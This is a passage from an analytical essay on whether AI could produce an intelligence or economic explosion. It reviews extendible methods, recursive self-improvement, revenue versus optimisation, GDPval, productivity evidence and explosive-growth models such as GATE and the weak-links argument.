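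Scaling works only if the method keeps improving as it gets more resources. Chalmers describes a broader condition, calling a method of building AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that ordinary biological reproduction, though it produces intelligence, isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, since people can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

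In Chalmers's argument, extending the method that produced human-level AI yields AI somewhat above human level, and Good's loop produces the further gains. The people who built the human-level system can extend the method themselves, without help from AI. If they could extend it far enough, they wouldn't need the loop either.

The condition is also a problem for Karnofsky's predictor, because a program that copies the human method of prediction is a lot like an emulated brain. People could give it faster hardware and more data, but there would be no obvious way to improve the method itself. It might surpass us and then stop improving. Chalmers's answer for brain emulation would apply here too. A non-extendible AI could help people find an extendible method, and that help would start a loop in which AI helps improve AI.

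### One new algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic picture of a sudden takeoff, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a "brain in a box in a basement". The system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months through recursive self-improvement. In Karnofsky's version, the jump is also sudden, but it happens because somebody finds the right algorithm and runs it, without any recursive self-improvement.

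One objection is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that when a technology could be extremely profitable, a sudden breakthrough rarely unlocks massive new capabilities that people could have had years earlier. It offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but far more money and talent now go into looking for better AI algorithms than ever went into designing suitcases. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithms to many small changes, rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer.

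The history makes a single enormous jump unlikely in any given year, but it doesn't rule one out. A jump now could be more abrupt than it would have been in 2011, because a new algorithm that ran on existing chips could use huge data centres from the first day.

### Why recursive self-improvement got so much attention

Critics have asked why the early literature spent so long on recursive self-improvement when there are so many other routes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outlined a reply in 2022, which his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up as *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* According to Soares and Bensinger, the people the institute was arguing with around 2008 mostly thought that AI would never get far beyond humans, or that it would do so without disturbing existing trends. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its usual rate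 even after AI could contribute to the research. Hanson thought that the power lay in culture, so no superintelligence could outstrip the rest of humanity. The institute used recursive self-improvement to argue, against all of them, that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans behind. That conclusion did not depend on the first such AI understanding its own source code.

Soares still considers the argument correct, but he doesn't think the danger depends on it. If the first general AI has a complicated and messy mind, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it can work out how to improve itself. He says the big update of the preceding decade was the discovery that people might "fumble their way" to such an AI without understanding intelligence. He gives AlphaZero as an example of a system that quickly surpassed human culture without this kind of self-improvement.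 But it did so only in board games, where Karnofsky had already said that trial and error could work.

One reviewer disputed the history, saying that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI and that Yudkowsky, in a 2011 debate with Hanson, jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The reviewer concluded that self-improvement was central to what the institute expected and planned, as well as useful in arguments. That seems right, and Soares, who joined the field in 2013 or 2014, grants that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning. But this doesn't affect the claim about danger, because a mistaken guess about how people would build a superhuman AI is no reason to think that one built differently would be safe.

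### Whether a jump without a loop is an explosion

Under the outcome definition, a single jump counts as an intelligence explosion if it is fast and large enough, even though the word "explosion" suggests a chain reaction. The rise of human intelligence is the best available test of this idea. Tallinn told Karnofsky that intelligence was obviously "highly explosive" because of the disruption it had caused on Earth in the last 100,000 years.

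Human abilities improved through feedback loops, though none of our ancestors redesigned their own brains. Genewein and colleagues attribute the improvement to genes, culture, and cooperation through the division of labour. They think culture and cooperation accounted for most of the improvement in the recent past. Einstein could not have produced general relativity if he'd had to spend his days farming or hunting, even with every relevant textbook to hand. Ord describes a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer that is consistent with this account. Over the last million years, growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the population, through the loop between technology and population that Jones described.

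For most of Tallinn's 100,000 years, people had brains much like ours but lived in small groups and changed the planet fairly little. The dramatic changes came after farming. Better brains therefore made the explosion possible but did not produce it on their own, so the human case is poor evidence that a jump in intelligence is explosive without a loop.

However, the first humans had no libraries, laboratories or factories, and it took thousands of generations to build them. A new AI could read what people have written and run as thousands of copies within days, so it would not have to wait for a culture to accumulate. A jump that took AI far beyond every human scientist could then change the world quickly, even if no further improvement followed. It would be odd not to call that an intelligence explosion just because it involved no feedback.

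A single jump would probably soon be followed by others. An AI far better than people at most intellectual work would very likely be better at AI research too, unless its abilities were unusually uneven, and its owners would only have to ask it for a better design. They might choose not to for safety reasons, as Karnofsky thought he might in their place, but a competitor with a similar system could choose differently.

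## Why earning money differs from becoming a better optimiser

An AI that only translates documents can't design a better AI for its owners, however much money it earns them. In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky suggested that the Singularity Institute should be able to sell by-products such as translation software, and Tallinn replied that he cared about final results. Tallinn's reply may dismiss the money too quickly, since money buys chips, but earning money still affects AI progress differently from helping to build a successor.

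### The level of output and the rate of improvement

Suppose a company sells a translation system that saves its customers $10 billion a year. This raises the level of output, but the saving is no larger in the tenth year than in the first. Next year's AI will be no better than it would otherwise have been, unless some of the money is spent on AI research.

Another company builds a research tool that only its own laboratory uses. The tool saves a few million dollars a year, but it makes each generation of the company's AI 10% better at producing the next. After ten such gains, the AI is about 2.6 times as good at producing a successor (1.1^10).

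The translation customers could in principle put their whole saving into AI. Tom's Hardware reported the planned investment of four large technology companies in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. An extra $10 billion would raise that total by about 1.4%. If the customers contributed the same amount every year, investment would stay slightly higher, but the gain would not compound. In the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, the money raises *k* once, by about 1.4% if progress is proportional to investment, whereas each improvement in research ability raises *A*, which also determines how fast *A* grows next.

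Even 1.4% is a high estimate. If the seller charged customers a tenth of what they saved and put a fifth of its revenue into AI, it would add $200 million, or less than 0.03%.

The result depends on the assumed numbers. A research tool that improved each generation by only 0.14% would achieve no more in ten generations than the extra 1.4% of investment. The gains also have to stay at 10%. If each were half the size of the one before, ten of them would compound to only about 21%. Ten generations would take at least two and a half years if each needed three months of training.

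The four companies' planned investment was 77% higher than the year before, and at that pace it would grow 2.6-fold in about 20 months. So the example shows that one product's earnings are a weak way to speed up AI progress, but money in general can still matter a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly divide AI capability into narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. If nobody reinvests the extra output in AI, their condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating does not depend on broad capability. AI could then get better and better at improving algorithms while the economy grew much as before. They call this split a strong simplification, because an AI good at tasks with easily checked answers would probably also be good at much of mathematics and coding, which have other uses.

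### What revenue measures

The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human, so it is an extremely good optimiser in its narrow field. But it has no sales revenue, because its supply is unlimited and anyone can download it for free.

Prices also depend on competition. A company with the only AI that can reliably review contracts might charge nearly as much as a lawyer. If five rivals released equally good systems, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, even though the first system would review contracts as well as before. Revenue depends on how many people use a product too. A spelling checker with a billion users who each pay $1 a year brings in $1 billion a year, probably far more than a program could earn by finding one excellent design for a bridge.

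An improvement can even reduce revenue. If a developer halves the computing power its model needs for the same results, the model becomes a better optimiser, but competition may force the developer to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices.

Cunningham and colleagues expect revenue to be only a small share of the value AI creates. They cite online experiments in which Erik Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn.

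Revenue is still some evidence of ability, since businesses rarely keep paying for a system that doesn't work. But the most important user of an AI for the feedback loop may be the laboratory that made it, and revenue doesn't include the laboratory's own use.

### Definitions based on economically valuable work

Some definitions of advanced AI depend on economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can test for this without arguing about whether a machine really thinks. But "most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. The value of work also changes when machines take it over. Companies once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, and almost nobody would pay for that now.

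Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, turned the idea into a test at OpenAI. They built it as follows:

1. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within these, they selected 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, which together earn $3 trillion a year.
3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.
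4. The researchers priced each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage in that occupation.
5. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without labels to show which was which.

On a set of 220 tasks, the graders judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as the expert's. Developers have since released much stronger models.

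GDPval measures the quality of work rather than its sales, so it avoids most of the problems with revenue. The prices it assigns to tasks are less informative, because a seven-hour task in an occupation that pays $50 an hour counts as $350 even if an AI can do it for $1 and competition has lowered the market price to match.

GDPval also selects occupations by total wages, which tends to exclude small professions, and AI research employs very few people. It leaves out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge or on communication between people. Its tasks come with full instructions, whereas researchers have to decide which problem to work on and often have to find out what the problem is. A system could therefore match experts across most of GDPval, and transform a lot of office work, without being much good at designing its successor, and the reverse is also possible.

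### From revenue to better AI

Money affects AI progress mainly by paying for chips, data and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which a better model earns more, and its developer spends the money on more computing power to train an even better model. The AI doesn't have to do any AI research for this to happen. They think this loop is obviously already running within individual companies.

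The strength of the loop is the product of how strongly each step responds to the one before it. If chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue and chip prices stay the same, extra training compute can sustain an acceleration by itself only if revenue more than doubles each time computing power doubles. Otherwise, the loop still contributes to an acceleration, because its strength adds to that of the research loop.

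Growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough check. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold, which gives a ratio of log(3)/log(3.3), or 0.92. But better algorithms and wider adoption must have produced some of the revenue growth, so the effect of extra chips alone was probably well below the threshold of 1. The comparison also uses revenue from AI companies only, while many other companies use the chips too.

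According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies finance their spending largely from outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An AI can therefore bring in money for chips before it has earned much, provided investors believe that it or its successors will. But if investors lost confidence, spending could fall while the models were still improving.

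The revenue figures are not very firm. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and a month earlier The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised figures are usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, not a year's actual income. If both the latest figures are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four large firms planned to invest.

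The $725 billion figure is more reliable, since it comes from the companies' own plans. It is probably too low, because Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July, but it also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The best check is the chipmaker Nvidia's sales. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 26 July, so a very large amount of money is going into AI hardware.

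Developers need some of that hardware to serve customers rather than to train models and run experiments, so a popular product can at first take computing power away from research. Construction also takes time, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

If AI made the economy much more productive, there would be more output to reinvest. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI's effect on productivity to be small. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates it by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated in a Fortune article (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of US tasks within ten years. The paper's summary puts the gain in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined,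 at no more than 0.66% over the decade. Together, the two figures imply an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks.

Readers have sometimes mistaken numbers like these for annual growth. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that an earlier figure of 0.71% covered ten years, or about 0.07% a year, and treats 0.71 percentage points *a year* as plausible. Other forecasts are larger still. MIT Sloan contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of roughly 1% more GDP after ten years with McKinsey's of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion annually.

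A blog post, *AI Economics* (2026), compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic that applies the same framework to data on how people use Claude. Anthropic's estimate is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about 12 to 30 times Acemoglu's. People tend to use Claude for tasks where they expect it to help, which could make Anthropic's estimate too high. Even 1.8 points would be far below the 20% or 30% annual growth that economists have proposed as thresholds for a singularity or explosive growth.

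Other critics object to the framework. According to The Irish Times (2024), some think Acemoglu underplays how much AI could speed up science, and the economist Tyler Cowen says the model is wrong because many of the benefits will come from driving out the least productive firms. The objection about science matters most here, because multiplying tasks by savings gives a change in the level of output, with no term for AI that improves research and so makes later AI better. Leaving out that feedback makes little difference if it is weak, but if it is strong, the estimate could be right about translation, customer service and accounting and still be badly wrong about the decade as a whole.

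Acemoglu still put the ten-year productivity gain at about 0.55%, and the share of tasks that companies can profitably automate at about 5%, in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. He also said that very large gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. His forecast is therefore mostly a judgement about what AI will be able to do, and it does not rule out much larger effects from much more capable systems.

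### What firms and national statistics show

The firm studies of 2026 help explain how an impressive tool can add little to output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

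Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At that elasticity, if the two had equal weights at a given stage and human effort stayed the same, unlimited AI output would raise the result by only 2^(1/3) − 1, or 26%.

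The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of them in the first three months after launch did not. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

AI laboratories could face similar bottlenecks, so the amount of code an AI writes may be a poor measure of how fast it improves AI. But the study doesn't cover software that companies use only internally, which is the kind that matters for the feedback loop. A laboratory can use a better training method without waiting for customers to discover it.

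Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by Alex Imas, describes a Danish study of 25,000 workers in occupations where AI is especially useful. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. In another survey, finance chiefs believed that AI had raised productivity by considerably more than their firms' revenue indicated.

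The national figures are more encouraging, though economists disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He attributes this to a "J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology and get the benefits later. Imas found no clear effect in the national data at first, but revised figures changed his mind by March 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

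A single good year is weak evidence, especially since some of the growth could come from building data centres rather than using AI. If Brynjolfsson is right, AI has raised output sooner than Acemoglu's estimate would suggest. But how fast office work grows would not show whether AI was improving itself.

### Whether GDP would give a warning

A dangerous system would probably show up late in GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and GDP growth "lagging indicators", because electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. An AI that stayed inside a laboratory might not spread at all. Statisticians generally value a company's own research by what it costs, so if an AI did a hundred times as much research for the same money, GDP would hardly change. If the company moved chips from paying customers to that research, its revenue could even fall.

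Economic statistics are also slow. In February 2026, the US government reduced its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If software progress doubled every few months, it could double several times before statisticians settled the figures for its first year.

One reply is that large effects should show up in markets first. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would be enormously valuable, and competition gives companies a strong reason to sell each new ability as soon as they have it. Investors who expected AI to bring huge profits would bid up the shares of AI companies before those profits arrived. People who expected to be far richer in a few years would borrow more and save less, which would tend to raise long-term interest rates.

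This is a good reply for AI that improves gradually and in public. Investors have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI while its effect on GDP is still in dispute. But they can respond only to what they know, and a company may keep its best system secret for safety or competitive advantage. Investors would also have little reason to bet on a catastrophe if nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

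Rising share prices can also be a false alarm. In 2024, according to The Irish Times, analysts at Barclays and Goldman Sachs were already warning that spending on AI could create a speculative bubble. Even an accurate share price mostly reflects expected profit, so it could rise as much for a company about to sell a lot of translation as for one whose AI was about to design its successor.

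## Whether broad automation could be explosive by itself

Acemoglu and most of his critics estimate what AI will do for an economy in which people still do most of the work. In that setting, one more useful product makes little difference to growth. Carl Shulman, who studies how an intelligence explosion might unfold, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that a fax machine might raise office productivity by 0.1%, far too little for explosive growth. The strongest case that economic value could produce explosive growth assumes a much more capable product. If AI and robots could replace workers, companies could build labour as they now build machines, and spend the proceeds on building more.

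### Labour that companies can build

Suppose an economy has machines worth 100, and a fixed number of people use them to produce 40 a year. Each year, owners reinvest half of output and 10% of the machines wear out, so in the first year the stock gains 20, loses 10 and grows to 110. But extra machines are of limited use without extra people to run them. If capital accounts for 30% of production, doubling the machines raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23) but doubles the amount that wears out. Growth stops when the stock reaches about 269, because the 27 a year that owners reinvest then only pays for replacements.

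Now suppose AI and robots do all the work, and the stock of 100 includes them. Doubling the stock doubles the workforce too, so output doubles. The stock of 100 still yields 40 and grows to 110 in the first year, but the 110 then yields 44, and growth continues at 10% a year. The economy doubles in about seven years with no improvement in technology.

If the same stock yielded 100 a year, owners would reinvest 50 and lose 10. The economy would grow by 40% a year and double in about two years. A yield of 80 would be enough for 30% growth, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

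Growth is still exponential in both cases. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant *A* times the capital stock *K*. A higher yield shortens every doubling equally, so the tenth doubling still takes as long as the first. Growth accelerates only if the yield keeps rising as the economy gets bigger, either because technology improves or because of increasing returns to scale (doubling all the machines and workers more than doubles output).

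### Models of explosive growth

In 2018, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them at a pace the economists set in advance. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that growth can be explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but any tasks still left to humans may hold growth back. In the 2018 model, growth can stay limited even when nearly all tasks are automated.

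Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tried to put numbers on the argument. Their first model adds research to the AK example. Let *d* measure returns to scale, so that doubling all the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^*d*. Growth is then faster than exponential if

*d* + λ/β > 1,

where λ/β is the returns to research. For AI that only improves its own software, λ/β had to exceed 1 by itself. Here it only has to make up for any shortfall in *d*, because machines can also reproduce themselves through ordinary production. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, so *d* could be as low as 0.68.

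In the earlier example, *d* is 1. If a fixed share of the machines did research, each doubling of the stock would eventually improve technology by about 25% (2^0.32). The yield would rise from 40 to 50 and then 62, and the growth rate from 10% to 15% and then 21%. So broad automation could bring accelerating growth even if ideas get much harder to find across the economy than they seem to in AI software.

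Their second model leaves out new technology altogether and asks how cheap an AI worker would have to be for 30% growth. Using US figures for capital and the labour force, they get

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations per second, at a cost of $15,000. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, which is normal for a Western country.

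This result depends heavily on the cost assumptions. The $15,000 appears to be the cost of a year's computing, not of adding a worker to the stock. The chip they describe costs $60,000 to buy and power for three years and does the work of about 1.6 brains, or $37,500 per worker, which raises the required saving to 38%. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, as some estimates suggest, they agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But computing prices halve about every 2.5 years, so the same computing would be sixteen times cheaper after ten years. The model also leaves out robots, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. The argument is therefore more convincing for office work than for plumbing, at least until robots get much cheaper.

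Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, if AI automates nearly everything, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They think a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

### What GATE adds

*GATE*, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, also covers the period before full automation. It works as a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips and in research on hardware and algorithms.
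2. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
4. These workers produce output together with people and other capital, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

In the model, labour gradually becomes something the economy can build, and growth approaches that of an AK model, where output is proportional to capital. Technology outside AI stays fixed, partly because letting it improve would often make future consumption infinite, which the method for choosing investments can't handle. Holding it fixed probably makes the model's estimates of long-run growth too low.

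GATE also makes fast construction expensive. Adding *I* to a capital stock of *K* costs *I* + *aI*²/(2*K*), where *a* sets the size of the penalty. If *a* is two years, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 10% more than the machines themselves, and adding 50% costs 50% more.

Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They also ran a version in which investors were uncertain, developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers couldn't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

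GATE's default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast episode on the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, reacted with disbelief. GATE also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, roughly 60 times what the four largest technology companies invested that year. These figures are so high partly because the model assumes AI can do any job without robots or other extra equipment. GATE is therefore nearly useless for predicting dates. Its more interesting result is that growth could rise a lot well before full automation, though this depends on how well automated tasks can substitute for the rest.

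Not every model of worker-replacing AI predicts such fast growth. RAND, a US research organisation, compared a world where AI fully replaces workers with one where it only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far below 30%.

### Whether most of the value lies in research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, disputes a common belief among the heads of AI companies that AI will transform the economy mainly through science. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute only 0.4 percentage points of this to public and private research and development (R&D), about half of the growth to more capital per worker, and much of the rest to better management, learning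 on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI that could do any job would produce far more value outside research than in it.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. A system that could handle toxic samples, operate laboratory equipment and coordinate a long project could probably already do many ordinary jobs. They therefore expect a "general automation explosion", with waves of job losses long before any scientific explosion. The forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* contrasts this with the more common story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

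One good reply is that companies buy more capital partly because technology has made it more productive, so counting all capital growth separately understates research's contribution. If labour accounts for 60% of production, technological progress of 0.8% a year would eventually raise labour productivity by about 1.3% a year. Research would then explain roughly 35% of the growth since 1988 instead of 20%.

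The past share also comes from a world where the number of human researchers grew slowly, so it isn't direct evidence of what a thousandfold increase would do. Even with returns to research of 0.32, a thousand times the research effort would eventually make the economy about nine times as productive (1,000^0.32). Medical scientists are also a poor guide to AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers.

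Another objection is that GDP can miss much of what research is worth. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to output. Erdil and Barnett do agree that new technology is essential for long-run growth, but they think formal research produces only part of it. They make a strong case that most of AI's *economic* value will come from ordinary work. But that is much weaker evidence about what will make AI more capable, because a small research field can produce very little income and still determine how good the next model is.

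### The tasks hardest to automate

The most serious argument against explosive growth is that production depends on its slowest parts. If a house needs a design, planning permission and a roof, a million free designs won't produce a million houses. Economists call the tasks that hold back output weak links. Jones and Tonetti model them with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does very little to make up for a shortage of another.

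They calculate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and automating it perfectly would raise GDP by less than 2%. Perfectly automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by just under 20%.

Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains than Jones and Tonetti from a similar formula. With 10% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.5, output becomes 100 times as large in Erdil and Besiroglu's version and 10 times as large in Jones and Tonetti's. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the workers and machines freed by automation to the remaining tasks, which then get ten times the resources, while Jones and Tonetti leave those workers and machines out.

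This matters for cognitive work too. Suppose the other two-thirds of GDP is split evenly between physical labour and capital. If every displaced office worker moved into physical work and did it equally well, automating cognitive work would raise output by about 48%. Few accountants could become electricians within a year, so the smaller number is a better guide to the short run. Over ten or twenty years, I expect the gain to fall somewhere between the two.

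Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change as machines take over more tasks, including research. One simulation assumes machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950, and the other assumes they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
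| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Some tasks might always need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of calming a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If such tasks made up 5% of the total, automating the other 95% perfectly would multiply output by about 3.6, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If machines could eventually do every task, growth would explode. In the private-business simulation, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not rule out a later explosion.

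The simulations rely on shaky historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the paper's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, higher than in the March draft. Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, since automating each one removes a remaining bottleneck. Steady automation could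 therefore bring years of slow growth before growth becomes very fast as the last tasks are automated.

Both sides expect explosive growth if machines can do every task. Their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links, which delay AI's benefits, may also make it more dangerous. Someone who used AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, could do enormous damage.

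### Energy, land, regulation and time to build

Robots need energy and land, and limits on these would end an explosion but probably wouldn't prevent one from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow more than 60-fold before habitable land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year.

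Time to build is a tighter constraint. China's economy has sustained around 10% growth a year, with a peak of about 15%, so explosive growth would require building twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. The effect is larger in the simple example with a yield of 100, where growth would fall from 40% a year to about 23% if each new machine took two extra years to come into use.

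Governments could slow growth further by restricting large training runs or requiring that people do certain jobs in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to block explosive growth, because any country that held back would give up a lot of wealth and military power. They note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers frequently got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a profitable technology to itself, but weaker evidence that it can't restrict how people use the technology at home. A law requiring a human doctor to approve treatment, for example, would create a weak link however good the AI was.

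### An explosion of output or of intelligence

No machine gets smarter in the AK example. Robots as able as an average worker could double the economy every two years without any AI ever surpassing a human scientist, which would be an explosion of output but not an intelligence explosion.

The extra money alone might not speed up AI much. The supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year largely because companies keep spending more on them, and spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Suppose it eventually grows only as fast as the economy, while computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute would then grow 4.6-fold a year in an economy growing by 3%, and 6.3-fold in one growing by 40%. A thousandfold increase, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take 4.5 years in the first economy and 3.8 in the second.

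Labour would make a bigger difference. Machines that could do every job could also do AI and chip research, so algorithms and chips might improve much faster than they do now. An output explosion based on full automation would probably lead to an intelligence explosion if the returns to that research were high enough, but one that relied on robots in warehouses and AI in call centres might not.

The two loops could also remove each other's bottlenecks. If AI research ran short of computing power for experiments, a growing economy could supply more chips, electricity and data, as Cunningham and colleagues also note. Shulman pointed out to Patel that a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards, while better software can run on all existing chips. An economy that had spent ten years building data centres would therefore gain much more from a sudden advance in algorithms than today's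 economy would.

On the other hand, smarter AI could work out how to automate the tasks that hold back output. For example, automating much physical work depends on better robot hands. If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, one AI that solved that problem could raise economic growth more than millions of AIs doing office work.

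## What ability across many domains adds

Both routes to an intelligence explosion depend on how easily a system can move between fields. An AI trained mostly on programming would have to learn a good deal about mechanics, materials and factories before it could design a better robot hand. A program that could only plan delivery rounds would never design its own successor, however well it planned them.

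### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He also proposed a way to measure the optimisation:

1. List all the outcomes that could have happened.
2. Rank them by how well they fit the system's goal.
3. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved.
4. Calculate log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good), which gives the answer in bits.

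An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. Each additional bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well. A route planner that found the single best order for thirty stops would achieve about 108 bits.

The result depends on which set of outcomes and which ranking somebody chooses. Suppose the planner finds the shortest of 1,024 routes, which scores 10 bits. A dispatcher who counts only the 32 routes that a sensible driver would consider gets 5 bits for the same route. The owner of a toll road might rank the routes by the tolls they bring in, and if the shortest route came last, it would score 0 bits. Yudkowsky thought people often judge AI as the dispatcher does, giving a machine no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them and so concluding that the field has made no progress.

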